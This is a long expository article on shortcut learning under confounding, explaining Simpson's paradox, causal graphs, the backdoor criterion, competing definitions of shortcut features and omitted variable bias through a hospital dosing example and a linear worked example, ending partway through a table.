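# Shortcut learning under confounding: how predictors come to rely on features correlated with a confounder

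## Treatments, confounders and backdoor paths

A machine-learning model takes a shortcut when it relies on an input whose correlation with the outcome in the training data will not hold where people later use the model. Confounding, an older problem from statistics, occurs when a treatment and an outcome share a common cause, called a confounder, which makes them vary together even if the treatment has no effect. The two problems occur together in ordinary records, where a model that predicts an outcome from a treatment and a confounder usually also receives other columns, some of which correlate with the confounder without affecting the outcome.

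Suppose a hospital treats one disease with one drug. The treatment T is the dose, high or low, and the outcome Y is recovery. Doctors give the high dose more often to severe cases, and severe cases recover less often at any dose, so severity C is a confounder. Each patient's record also lists their ward, S. Most severe patients are on ward B and most mild ones are on ward A, but both wards give the same care. Moving a patient between wards would not affect recovery, but knowing the ward still helps predict who will recover.

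### One table, two answers

Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *Causal Inference in Statistics*, give a table of 700 patients that fits this case. Their patients chose whether to take a drug, and their confounder is gender. With high and low dose in place of drug and no drug, and mild and severe cases in place of men and women, the counts are these:

| | High dose | Low dose |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 81 of 87 recovered (93%) | 234 of 270 recovered (87%) |
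| Severe | 192 of 263 recovered (73%) | 55 of 80 recovered (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 recovered (78%) | 289 of 350 recovered (83%) |

Patients on the high dose do better than those on the low dose among both mild and severe cases, but worse overall. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It occurs because 263 of the 350 patients on the high dose had severe cases, compared with 80 of the 350 on the low dose, so the overall figure for the high dose mostly reflects patients who were likely to do badly anyway.

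The same thing happens in real data. Julious and Mullee (1994), in *Confounding and Simpson's paradox*, used a 1986 comparison of kidney-stone treatments in which stone size corresponds to severity. *Causal Confirmation Measures* reports overall success rates of 78 and 83 per cent, but the treatment with the lower overall rate did better for both small and large stones. Stone size mattered much more than treatment. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* reports a gap of 16 percentage points between stone sizes (88 against 72) and 5 between treatments.

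### Chains, forks and colliders

Deciding which row of the table to believe requires an account of what causes what. A causal graph gives that account, with a node for each variable and an arrow for each direct influence. The hospital's graph has four arrows: C → T, C → Y, T → Y and C → S. As Pearl (1995) points out in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, much of a graph's content is in the arrows it leaves out. Leaving out an arrow from S to Y means assuming that the ward has no effect on recovery.

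Three small arrangements make up every larger graph. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, illustrate them with sunlight:

- In a chain, one variable affects another through a third. Sunlight damages skin cells, and damaged cells lead to cancer. Sunlight and cancer go together, but among people with the same cell damage, knowing their exposure to the sun adds nothing about their risk.
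- In a fork, one variable causes two others. Sunlight damages skin cells and also raises vitamin D. Vitamin D levels therefore predict cell damage, although taking supplements would not affect the cells at all. Among people with equal exposure the association disappears.
- In a collider, two variables cause a third. Sunlight and genetic predisposition both contribute to cell damage, and in the whole population they have nothing to do with each other. Among people with damaged cells they do: somebody who has the damage and hardly ever goes out probably has the predisposition.

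The vitamin D level is in the same position as the ward label. Both are a side effect of the common cause.

Conditioning on a variable means looking only at people who share a value of it, which *Causal Inference in Statistics* describes as filtering the data. A path is any run of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point, and an open path carries statistical association. The three arrangements determine which paths are open. Without any conditioning, a path is open if it contains no collider and blocked if it contains at least one. Conditioning on the middle variable of a chain or fork blocks the path there. Conditioning on a collider removes its block, as does conditioning on a descendant of the collider (a variable further down the arrows from it), which is easier to do by accident. In an example from *D-separation for applied researchers* (2025), sex and nutrition both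 affect whether someone plays basketball, so a study that recruits only players can find the two associated even if they are unrelated in the population.

If every path between two variables is blocked, the variables are d-separated, which means they are independent given whatever one has conditioned on. An open path nearly always produces an association, but precisely tuned effects can cancel along it (Kelter, 2022, *Bayesian identification of structural coefficients in causal models*).

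### The backdoor criterion

Two paths join dose and recovery. The first, T → Y, is the effect the doctors care about. The second, T ← C → Y, is what Pearl calls a backdoor path, meaning a path that starts with an arrow into the treatment. It is a fork, so it is open and carries association that has nothing to do with the drug's effect.

Pearl's backdoor criterion identifies which variables to condition on to remove this association. A set of variables qualifies if it contains no descendant of the treatment and blocks every path between treatment and outcome that has an arrow into the treatment. Severity meets both conditions, but the ward label does not block the backdoor path because it is only connected to a variable on that path. Comparing patients within a ward therefore leaves the path open.

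Blocking a backdoor path does not always require adjusting for the confounder itself, though. In *The Effects of Interventions*, the third chapter of their textbook, Pearl, Glymour and Jewell discuss a drug study that did not record socioeconomic status, which influences both who takes the drug and what patients weigh. Weight in turn affects recovery. The backdoor path runs from the drug back to status, then through weight to recovery, and adjusting for weight blocks it. Adjusting for a ward label would block the path through severity only if severity affected recovery entirely through the ward.

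The table can also show why descendants of the treatment are excluded from adjustment. Pearl and colleagues take the same counts, swap the two treatment columns, and replace gender with blood pressure measured at the end of the study. The drug now looks worse in each blood-pressure group but better overall. The overall row is the right one here because the drug works partly by lowering blood pressure, so comparing patients with equal final blood pressure removes part of its benefit. The counts alone cannot distinguish this case from the one with gender. For the same reason, *Variable selection for causal inference, prediction, and descriptive research* argues against choosing adjustment variables by a data-driven procedure, which ignores time order and causal structure.

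### The adjustment formula

Write do(T = t) for an intervention that sets the dose to t for everybody, whatever the doctors would have chosen. In the graph, this deletes the arrow from C to T. Two things stay as they were: the share of severe cases in the population, and the way patients of a given severity respond to a given dose. With the arrow gone, dose and severity are also independent, so each dose group has the population's mix of severities. Averaging over that mix gives the adjustment formula:

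$$P(Y \mid do(T=t)) = \sum_c P(Y \mid T=t, C=c)\,P(C=c)$$

The raw recovery rate is nearly the same sum:

$$P(Y \mid T=t) = \sum_c P(Y \mid T=t, C=c)\,P(C=c \mid T=t)$$

The raw and adjusted rates differ only in their weights. The raw rate weights each severity by its share of the patients who got dose t, and the adjusted rate weights it by its share of all patients. In the table, 357 of the 700 patients are mild cases and 343 are severe, so the adjusted rate's weights are 0.51 and 0.49.

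- High dose: 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 = 0.833
- Low dose: 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 = 0.779

Adjustment turns a deficit of 4.6 points for the high dose into an advantage of 5.4 points. (The textbook's figure is 5.0 because it uses rounded percentages.) A randomised trial needs no such correction for bias. If a coin flip determines the dose, severity does not influence it, so the two sets of weights differ only by chance and the raw comparison already estimates the effect.

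The formula has a precondition. Multiplying and dividing each term by P(T = t | C = c) puts it into a second form:

$$P(Y \mid do(T=t)) = \sum_c \frac{P(T=t, Y, C=c)}{P(T=t \mid C=c)}$$

The denominator is the propensity score, the probability that a patient of severity c gets dose t. It must be above zero for every severity that occurs in the population, a condition known as overlap or positivity. The table satisfies this condition, since 24 per cent of mild cases got the high dose and 23 per cent of severe cases got the low one. If the doctors had given every severe patient the high dose, the cell for severe cases on a low dose would be empty, and more data from that hospital would not fill it. A trained model would still output a prediction for such a patient, but the prediction would come from the model's form, such as a straight line extended past the data, because there would be no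 relevant training examples.

### What standard training aims at

There are now three quantities that somebody might want from the hospital's data. E[Y | T] is the average outcome among patients who happened to get a given dose, 0.780 for high and 0.826 for low. E[Y | T, C] is the average among patients with a given dose and severity, the four cells of the table. E[Y | do(T)] is the average if everyone got that dose, 0.833 and 0.779. (Y counts as 1 for recovery and 0 otherwise, so these averages are probabilities.)

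Standard training, which the machine-learning literature calls empirical risk minimisation, chooses the model with the lowest average error on the training data. Suppose the error is the squared difference between prediction and outcome, and let X stand for whatever inputs the model receives. For patients who share an input value x, the expected error of predicting a number a is

$$E[(Y-a)^2 \mid X=x] = \mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X=x) + (E[Y \mid X=x] - a)^2$$

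The first term does not depend on a, and the second is zero exactly when a equals the conditional mean. So with enough data and a flexible enough model, standard training on X produces a model that predicts E[Y | X]. If dose is the only input, this is E[Y | T], and the model will predict 78 per cent for the high dose and 83 per cent for the low.

For a new patient from the same hospital, under the same prescribing habits, no other function of the dose has a lower expected squared error than these predictions. But they are a bad guide to choosing a dose, and they stop being good predictions as soon as the prescribing changes. If the hospital began to assign doses by coin flip, recovery would be about 83 per cent on the high dose and 78 per cent on the low, close to the reverse of what the model predicts. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar reversal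 with a continuous input in a simulation. The outcome rises with the input within each environment, but the environments differ in the average level of a hidden confounder, and a linear regression on the pooled data slopes downwards.

Developers often add regularisation to the training objective, minimising the average error plus a penalty, which is λ times some measure of the size of the model's coefficients, such as the sum of their squares. Setting λ = 0 gives standard training. A larger λ pulls the coefficients towards zero, which worsens the fit to the training data but usually makes the predictions steadier when data are scarce. The penalty does not depend on which features are causes, so the same rule shrinks the coefficients of severity and the ward.

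Developers normally hold back part of their data and score the finished model on it. Castro and colleagues stress that a good score on this held-out part may not carry over to patients elsewhere, because the held-out data come from the same source as the training data. Out-of-distribution testing uses data from a different source, such as another hospital, a later year or a changed policy. *Semiparametric Inference for Counterfactual Regression under Intervention-Driven Shift* (Kim, 2025) simulates a changed policy. In its equations, treatment lowers the outcome by 10 units and about 75 per cent of patients get it. A background variable, which ranges from 0 to 10, raises the outcome and makes treatment less likely. A regression of the outcome on the background variable alone therefore reflects this prescribing pattern. For a patient in the middle of the range, the average outcome is about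 9.4. If the odds of treatment are cut to a hundredth, the average rises to about 16.9, but the regression, fitted to the old pattern, still predicts about 9.4.

### The ward label once severity is known

Suppose nine in ten severe patients are on ward B, nine in ten mild patients are on ward A, and only severity links the ward to dose or recovery. Recovery is then about 87 per cent on ward A and 74 per cent on ward B. A model that receives only the ward label will learn this 13-point gap, and the gap will reappear in held-out patients from the same hospital. In a hospital with the same patients that assigns beds in order of arrival, both wards would recover at 80 per cent, so the label would not help predict recovery.

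Now give the model the dose and the exact severity along with the ward. Two paths run from S to Y, namely S ← C → Y and S ← C → T → Y. Both pass through the fork at C, so conditioning on C blocks both, and it follows that

$$E[Y \mid T, C, S] = E[Y \mid T, C]$$

Mild patients on a given dose recover equally often on either ward, and so do severe ones. The linear case is just as clean. Kelter writes the graph of treatment, confounder and outcome as a pair of equations, which in the hospital's letters are T = βC + U_T and Y = αT + γC + U_Y, where the U terms are independent noise. Least squares on T and C recovers α, the effect of the dose, as the sample grows. Add a column for the ward and its coefficient goes to zero. (Leave out C and the dose takes credit for part of γ, which is omitted variable bias.)

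C also satisfies the backdoor criterion, so E[Y | T = t, C = c] is the average outcome that patients of severity c would have if the hospital set their dose to t. Averaging this over the population's distribution of severity gives E[Y | do(T = t)]. So given exact severity and overlap, a model trained only to predict outcomes also learns the quantity a doctor would want when choosing a dose, and it does not need the ward as an input.

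Predictors trained on real records nevertheless use columns like the ward label. The derivation assumed that severity is recorded without error, that every cell has enough patients, and that training reaches the conditional mean. It does not show what a model will do with S when one of these assumptions fails.

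## What makes a feature a shortcut

The ward label predicts recovery in a hospital that assigns beds by severity, but not in one that assigns them in order of arrival. Several proposed definitions of a shortcut cover this kind of change. They classify the ward label the same way but differ on some ordinary cases.

### How the term arose

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the name shortcut learning to a problem already known by several other names, including dataset bias, anti-causal learning and the Clever Hans effect. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but had actually learned to read the faces of his questioners, and he could not answer when he could not see them. The paper also tells a story about laboratory rats that seemed to navigate a maze by the colours of its walls, even though rats see colour poorly,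 but were actually using the smell of the paint.

In one example, a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. Every star in the training images was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. At least three features could therefore be used to classify the images: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Held-out images from the same source have the same layout, so all three features work well on them too. The network learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to chance on images where location no longer matched the category.

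Geirhos and colleagues classify features by the tests they pass. An overfitting feature works on the training data but fails on held-out data from the same source. A shortcut feature works on both the training and held-out data but fails on out-of-distribution data. An intended feature works everywhere the developer meant it to.

With this definition, we can identify a shortcut only after somebody has thought of the right test. The definition also depends on what the developer intended, which Geirhos and colleagues describe as "in the eye of the beholder". The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a plain-language version by some of the same researchers, points out that location and shape are equally valid solutions given the training setup. If the task had been to report which diagonal an object was on, location would have been the intended feature.

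A model can fail an out-of-distribution test without having taken a shortcut. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026), a paper on detecting fake speech, notes that almost any model gets worse when conditions change, even if it learned the right features. It treats fragility as a symptom of shortcut learning and bases its definition of a shortcut on the causal structure.

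### Conserved paths

Bellamy, Hernán and Beam (2022), in *A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction*, had already based a definition on causal graphs. In their example, a model learns to diagnose COVID-19 from chest X-rays taken at four hospitals, and its developers want to use it both there and elsewhere. Some of the four treat more COVID-19 patients than others, and the X-rays have hospital-specific watermarks. A fifth hospital, where the model will also run, uses no watermark. Bellamy and colleagues sort the input features into three classes:

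- A non-shortcut feature connects to the target only through open paths that are conserved, meaning that they are the same in training and deployment. Lung opacity is one, because COVID-19 affects the lungs whichever hospital takes the X-ray.
- A shortcut feature connects to the target through at least one open path that is not conserved. The watermark is one, because its link to COVID-19 runs through the admitting hospital and does not exist at the fifth hospital.
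- An irrelevant feature has no open path to the target in the training data. The number of ribs is one.

With enough data, training discards irrelevant features and keeps the rest. It cannot separate the watermark from lung opacity, because both predict the disease in the training data. Telling them apart requires knowledge of the hospitals.

Bellamy and colleagues describe three causal structures that can link a shortcut feature to its target. In the first, the target causes the feature, as when COVID-19 influences which hospital admits a patient and therefore which watermark appears. In the second, the feature and the target share a common cause in training but not in deployment. In the third, the feature causes the target in training but not in deployment.

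Only the common-cause structure, S ← C → Y, is confounding. The ward label has this structure, but the arrow from severity to ward disappears when a hospital fills beds in order of arrival. Attributing the 13-point gap between the wards to the ward itself would be a confounding error.

### Confounders, mediators, proxies and chance

"Confounder" describes a variable's causal position, while "shortcut feature" describes whether the paths linking it to the outcome stay stable when conditions change. The ward causes neither dose nor recovery, so it cannot be a confounder. Severity is a confounder, but it can also be a shortcut feature. If a model receives severity without the dose, part of the association it learns between severity and recovery comes through C → T → Y, and that path changes when doctors change how they prescribe. Kim's simulated policy change made use of this.

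A mediator lies on a path from treatment to outcome, as blood pressure does in the drug example from Pearl and colleagues. Blood pressure predicts recovery through the drug's mechanism, so blood pressure is not a shortcut wherever that mechanism stays the same.

Some proxies are harmless even though they don't cause the outcome they predict. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon determines both the tidal range and how bright the night is, so brightness predicts the tide fairly well, although changing the brightness would not change the tide. This graph is a fork, like the one that connects ward and recovery. The difference is that nobody can change how the moon affects the tide, whereas a hospital manager can change how patients are assigned beds.

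A chance correlation arises without any path connecting the feature to the label. In a small sample, the number of ribs might happen to correlate with COVID-19, but the correlation will fade as more data come in, and held-out data will usually expose it. A shortcut feature's correlation with the label is real in the training population, so it will persist in larger samples and in held-out data from the same population.

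Whether a feature causes the label does not determine whether it is a shortcut. Lung opacity is a non-shortcut feature even though it does not cause COVID-19, and one of the three structures has a shortcut feature that does cause the target. These cases rule out the common summary that a shortcut is a feature with a non-causal correlation to the label. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) cites Bellamy and colleagues for this view.

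### "Confounder" as a name for the shortcut

Many machine-learning papers call the shortcut itself a "confounder". *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024), a survey of the field, finds that researchers have studied one problem under the names shortcut, spurious correlation, Clever Hans behaviour and confounder, mostly without defining them precisely. It reports that most machine-learning papers use "confounder" in a sense other than the causal one. To avoid confusion, it recommends using "shortcut" for the misleading feature and keeping "confounder" for a common cause.

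The survey's running example is a model that has to tell land birds from water birds in photographs, where water birds usually appear in front of water. According to the survey, a bird's characteristics determine both where it lives and which kind of bird it is, so the characteristics are the confounder and the background is the shortcut. Somebody who calls the background the confounder is confusing it with the bird's characteristics, which the model should use.

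Confusing a shortcut with a confounder can also lead to bad advice. The usual remedy for a confounder is to condition on it, which works for severity but not for the ward label.

The loose usage has continued since the survey. *Intervention, Not Shared Latents* (2026), a paper on generating audio and video, uses "confounding" for the strength of the spurious correlation in its training data. "Spurious" is not much more precise. In statistics it means that a correlation is not causal, but Bell and Wang found that only 12 of the 287 machine-learning papers they reviewed on the subject relied on a causal definition.

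Steinmann and colleagues call a correlation spurious if it links the target to a feature that is not relevant to solving the task as intended, and they say that a shortcut appears when a model relies on such a correlation. These correlations may exist in the world, like the one between water birds and water, or come from sampling, as when only the water-bird photographs have a photographer's signature. Under this definition, the background is spurious even if every future photograph shows birds in their usual habitat. Bellamy and colleagues would class the background as a non-shortcut feature in that case, because its path would be conserved.

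### Three hard cases

Suppose the COVID-19 model is used only at the four hospitals that supplied its training data. The path to the watermark is then conserved, so the watermark is a non-shortcut feature. This seems correct as far as prediction goes, because a patient whose X-ray comes from the hospital with the most COVID-19 cases is more likely to have the disease. The definition depends only on whether a prediction will hold up, so it can classify the watermark as a non-shortcut feature even though the watermark would be little help to a doctor, who could not use it to distinguish between two patients at the same hospital.

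The path may not be conserved even within the same hospitals, because they might redistribute their COVID-19 patients or change their watermarks. *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) describes a similar case in which an X-ray's text, orientation and colouring depend on the hospital department. A pneumonia model that relies on this style becomes unreliable in new departments, and also in the old ones if they change their equipment or protocols.

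Brain scans are a harder case because a feature can have both a conserved path and an unconserved one. *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (2025) shows that a model can infer a person's sex from a brain scan with high accuracy. It also reports that models trained to diagnose Alzheimer's on deliberately unbalanced sets used sex as a shortcut. In such a set, both sex and diagnosis influence whether a scan is included. Inclusion is therefore a collider, and training on the included scans conditions on it, which opens a path between sex and diagnosis that does not exist among patients in general. Bellamy and colleagues mention that colliders can produce structures beyond their three.

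But sex can also predict disease for reasons that hold everywhere. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, point out that breast cancer is more common in women, and that removing such information may make a clinical model worse. Under the path definition, sex is a shortcut feature if even one of its paths is unconserved. Brown and colleagues instead look at how the attribute affects the model's performance. They call an effect shortcut learning if it makes performance less equal between patient groups without considerably improving it overall, and they let the user decide how much improvement is considerable. They also warn that a model can encode an attribute without using it to make predictions.

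Whether a feature is a shortcut also depends on the target. *Biological sex classification with structural MRI data shows increased misclassification* (2019) describes a classifier that predicted sex itself from brain scans. It reached about 94 per cent balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on each sex) and did equally well on scans from a different scanner, but it made more errors on transgender women. The path from sex to brain structure apparently stayed the same across scanners, but not across every group of people whose scans the classifier might receive.

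A feature can also be a shortcut if it affects the outcome in only one setting. Subbaswamy and colleagues discuss a model that Caruana and colleagues examined in 2015. It predicted pneumonia deaths from hospital patients' records, and it learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. In Subbaswamy and colleagues' graph, asthma has a causal effect on death because the hospital tended to send asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. But the developers wanted to use the model to decide whom to admit, when patients would not yet have had that care. The model would have rated asthmatic patients as low-risk, which is dangerous. Keeping only features that cause the outcome would not have removed this shortcut.

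If the records had included intensive care, conditioning on it would have blocked the path from asthma. So whether a feature is a shortcut can depend on the model's other inputs, which the three classes do not mention explicitly. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, build this into their definition. They divide the inputs into core features K and spurious features S that satisfy

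$$S \not\perp Y \mid K \ \text{ in training}, \qquad S \perp Y \mid K \ \text{ in deployment}$$

where ⊥ means independence. In training, S has information about the outcome that K lacks, and in deployment it has none. If K contains the dose and the exact severity, the ward label fails the training condition and is not spurious. If the hospital records severity with errors, the ward gives extra information about how ill a patient really is, and the label meets the training condition. It also meets the deployment condition at a hospital that fills beds in order of arrival. But this definition misses associations that weaken or reverse without vanishing, because S then remains informative in deployment. Bellamy and colleagues' definition covers them, since the path has changed.

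### Two objections

Bellamy and colleagues accept that their classification depends on the deployment settings considered, so a feature can become a shortcut just because a new hospital buys the model. One might object to this, but the alternatives also depend on something outside the data, such as the developer's intention or what counts as relevant to the task. Bell and Wang found that researchers most often explained what makes a correlation spurious by appealing to generalisation, in 126 of the 287 papers, but rarely specified which distributions a model should generalise to. These cannot include every possible distribution, because every correlation fails in at least one and would therefore count as spurious.

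Listing the deployment settings at least lets others check the assumption, but developers have to anticipate those settings and understand the paths in each. Bellamy and colleagues admit that some shortcut features are hard for experts to spot or describe. For example, X-ray machines from different manufacturers leave traces in the image that people cannot see.

The other objection is that "conserved" has no measure. Bellamy and colleagues concede this too. They call their classification qualitative and informal, and hope others will build more formal versions. Subbaswamy and colleagues had published one three years earlier. They mark an arrow as unstable if its strength or mechanism can vary between settings. They prove that the distribution of the outcome given the inputs stays the same if no open path between the inputs and the outcome contains an unstable arrow and the mechanism that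 generates the outcome is stable. This makes the idea exact, but it still classifies arrows only as stable or unstable, without measuring how unstable they are. Li and colleagues propose a number, a "shortcut bias" between 0 and 1, but it measures how far a particular model wrongly relies on one feature over another, not how much a path changes between training and deployment.

The size of the change matters in practice. The model that receives only the ward label learned the 13-point gap at a hospital where nine in ten patients are on the expected ward. At a second hospital with the same mix of patients but only eight in ten on the expected ward, the true gap is about 10 points, and the model still has a lower squared error than one that ignores the ward. At six in ten, the true gap is about 3 points, and ignoring the ward is better. The two models have equal error at about seven in ten,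 where the true gap is half the learned one. Subbaswamy and colleagues found a similar trade-off in simulated and real data, where models that avoided unstable paths limited the worst-case error but could do worse on average than models that used them.

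## What a predictor absorbs when the confounder is missing or badly measured

The best predictor ignores the ward when it has the dose and the exact severity. But hospitals seldom record severity exactly. Suppose clerks enter the wrong severity for one patient in ten, regardless of dose, ward or outcome. The model then receives the recorded severity C* instead of the true severity C.

Among patients recorded as mild, about 25 per cent of those on the high dose are really severe, compared with 3 per cent of those on the low dose. Doctors still prescribe according to true severity, so most patients on the high dose are severe, and a record that lists one of them as mild is fairly likely to be wrong. So even among patients with the same recorded severity, the high-dose group is sicker. Adjusting for recorded severity gives the high dose an advantage of 1.0 point, compared with 5.4 points after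 adjusting for true severity and a deficit of 4.6 points with no adjustment.

The ward now helps predict recovery because it is a second, independent record of how ill a patient is. Among high-dose patients recorded as mild, about 92 per cent recover on ward A and 78 per cent on ward B, and a model with the lowest possible error has to predict that gap. Adjusting for the ward as well also raises the high dose's apparent advantage from 1.0 point to 3.0, which is closer to the truth. Both improvements depend on how this hospital assigns its beds.

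### The omitted variable theorem

A general formula for what a model absorbs in this way comes from Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*. Let X stand for all the inputs a model receives, and let C be a confounder it does not receive. Assume that their effects on the outcome add up:

$$E[Y \mid X, C] = \beta_0 + f(X) + g(C)$$

Here f(X) is the effect of the inputs and g(C) is the direct effect of the confounder, meaning the part of its influence that does not run through X. Both average zero over the population, so β₀ is the average outcome. The theorem is that the model with the lowest expected squared error adds the following to β₀:

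$$\hat f(X) = f(X) + E[g(C) \mid X]$$

The best predictor under squared error is the conditional mean, so the proof only has to work out E[Y | X]. Patients who share an input value x can differ in the confounder C, and averaging their expected outcomes over C gives E[Y | X = x]. The term f(x) is the same for all these patients, so averaging doesn't change it. The term g(C) varies between them, so averaging replaces it with E[g(C) | X = x], its mean among patients with that x.

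The extra term is association through the backdoor path. More data cannot remove it, because standard training estimates a quantity that includes it. If a model predicted only β₀ + f(X), its expected squared error would be higher by the variance of the extra term.

The theorem covers badly recorded confounders as well as missing ones, since the record can be one of the inputs in X. If neither the record nor the ward affects recovery, f depends only on the dose, but E[g(C) | X] depends on any input that helps to estimate severity.

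Pfeuffer and colleagues describe the bias as arising whenever the omitted variable directly affects the outcome and correlates with the inputs. But a strong confounder does not always produce bias. *Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which T = C² and Y = θT + C, where C follows a standard normal distribution. The confounder C fully determines both the treatment T and the part of the outcome Y that T leaves unexplained. Yet a model that receives only T learns the correct coefficient θ, because for any value of T, C is equally likely to be √T or −√T and so averages zero.

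If we add a feature S that equals 1 when C is positive and −1 when C is negative, the average of C given T and S is S√T, so the best predictor becomes θT + S√T. Here the non-causal feature introduces a bias that was not there before.

The hospital's table does not quite satisfy the additivity assumption, because the high dose helps mild cases by 6.4 points and severe ones by 4.3. Without additivity, one can still average E[Y | X, C] over the confounder, but the result no longer separates into two terms. Nab, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity analysis for bias due to a misclassfied confounding variable*, take this average for a yes-or-no confounder with recording errors. They find that even if the effects of treatment and true confounder are additive, the correct model for treatment and recorded confounder contains an interaction between the two. This is because the leftover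 difference in severity between dose groups generally differs between patients recorded as mild and those recorded as severe. A flexible model will therefore estimate different drug effects in the two recorded groups, even if the drug works equally well for everyone.

A confounder can also be present in the data but missing from the model. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, note that a language model works from a numerical representation of a text, which loses some of the text's information. A doctor's notes might describe severity clearly to a human reader, but if the representation blurs it, severity is still partly an omitted variable. The theorem then applies with the representation in place of X. Lin and colleagues consider some loss almost inevitable because raw text has so many more dimensions than its representation,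 but the lost information may not concern a confounder in any particular case. They also discuss variables that were never in the text, such as attributes of the people who wrote or labelled it.

Pfeuffer and colleagues go further and argue that shortcut learning should be equated with omitted variable bias. This seems too broad. The watermark on the COVID-19 X-rays can be a shortcut without any omitted common cause if the disease itself influences which hospital admits a patient. Conversely, the term E[g(C) | X] leads to bad predictions only if the relation between the inputs and the confounder changes in deployment. The theorem explains only the shortcuts that arise because the feature and the outcome share a cause.

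### Direct, mediated and residual effects

A confounder affects the outcome directly, through g(C), and also through the inputs, as severity does when it leads a doctor to choose a dose that then affects recovery. Only the direct effect ends up in the extra term. The effect that runs through the inputs is part of f(X), and Pfeuffer and colleagues separate it out like this:

$$f(X) = \underbrace{E[f(X) \mid C]}_{\text{mediated}} + \underbrace{f(X) - E[f(X) \mid C]}_{\text{residual}}$$

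The mediated part is the average effect of the inputs among people who share a value of the confounder, and the residual part is how far a person's inputs depart from that average. In the hospital, the mediated part reflects that severe patients tend to get the high dose, and the residual part reflects differences in dose among equally ill patients.

One example is a network that predicts alcohol misuse from brain scans. Sex is correlated with misuse through social and behavioural factors, and a network can infer sex from a scan. If sex is not a separate input, the network will assign a higher probability of misuse to any male-looking brain, even one with no changes related to the disorder. The term E[g(C) | X] represents this effect, where C is sex and X is the scan. The scan contains both features related to the disorder and features that only reveal the person's sex, so a developer cannot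 withhold the sex-related ones simply by dropping a column.

Age may affect the probability of misuse partly by changing the structure of the brain. This mediated influence is part of the brain's effect and remains in f(X) even when the model also receives age. It can carry causal information in a medical study, but someone concerned with fairness may want to exclude it. Making predictions uncorrelated with age removes this influence, which is different from removing omitted variable bias.

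The example comes from *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* (Rane, de Man and colleagues, 2022), which used data on about 1,182 young people, with brain scans taken at ages 14, 19 and 22, to predict misuse by age 22. Before applying any correction, the researchers checked whether sex and recruitment site could confound the analysis. Their models predicted both sex and site from the brain features better than chance, and predicted binge drinking better than chance from sex alone and from site alone. They found the same pattern for two other measures of misuse. Both links the theorem requires were therefore present, although these tests do not measure how much the misuse predictions relied on sex.

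### A linear example

The size of these effects is easiest to see with linear equations. The numbers below are invented for illustration and come from no study.

- The confounder C has mean 0 and variance 1.
- The treatment is T = 0.8C + noise, where the noise has variance 0.36, so that T has variance 1.
- The outcome is Y = T + 2C + noise.
- The recorded confounder C* and the non-causal feature S each equal C plus noise of variance 0.25.

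All the noise terms are independent and normally distributed. The true effect of T is 1, and S has no effect on anything. By the theorem, the best predictor from any set of these inputs is

$$T + 2\,E[C \mid \text{inputs}]$$

so the model's only remaining problem is to estimate C. When everything is normally distributed, the best estimate is an average of the available sources of information, each weighted by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its error.

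Without any input, C has mean 0 and variance 1, which counts as a reading of 0 with precision 1. Dividing T by 0.8 gives C plus an error of variance 0.36/0.64 = 0.5625, so T provides a reading with precision 1.78. C* and S each provide a reading with precision 4. The remaining variance of C is one divided by the total precision. Because C has a coefficient of 2 in the outcome, the squared error of the prediction is four times that variance, plus the noise in Y that no model can predict.

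When T is the only input, the total precision is 1 + 1.78 = 2.78. The estimate of C is (1.78/2.78) × (T/0.8) = 0.8T, so the coefficient of T is 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6. The excess squared error is 4/2.78 = 1.44.

**When the model receives T and an exact reading of C**, the reading has unlimited precision and gets all the weight in estimating C. The coefficients are 1 for T and 2 for C, with no excess error. If the model also receives S, the coefficient for S is 0.

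With T and C\* as inputs, the estimate of C has a total precision of 6.78. The weight on T is (1.78/0.8)/6.78 = 0.33, and the weight on C\* is 4/6.78 = 0.59. Doubling both weights, then adding the true effect of T to the first, gives coefficients of 1.66 for T and 1.18 for C\*. The excess error is 4/6.78 = 0.59.

With T, C\* and S as inputs, the total precision is 10.78. The weight on T falls to 0.21, and the weights on C\* and S are each 4/10.78 = 0.37. The coefficients are 1.41 for T and 0.74 each for C\* and S, and the excess error is 0.37.

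| Inputs | T | C or C* | S | Excess squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 2.60 | – | – | 1.44 |
| T, exact C | 1.00 | 2.00 | – | 0 |
| T, exact C, S | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| T, C* | 1.66 | 1.18 | – | 0.59 |
| T, C*, S | 1.41 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.37 |

The predictor absorbs S because the confounder is recorded imperfectly, so using S lowers the training error, by 0.22 in this case. The training has worked correctly. S has the same coefficient as the recorded confounder because both measure C equally well and the training data doesn't identify either as the official record. The model will keep that coefficient wherever it runs, including where S no longer tracks C.

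Measuring the confounder more accurately reduces the weight on S, but slowly. In the next table, the model receives T, C* and S, and only the error in C* changes. Reliability is the share of a measurement's variance that comes from the thing it measures.

| Reliability of C* | T | C* | S | Reduction in error from adding S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exact) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 1.17 | 1.49 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
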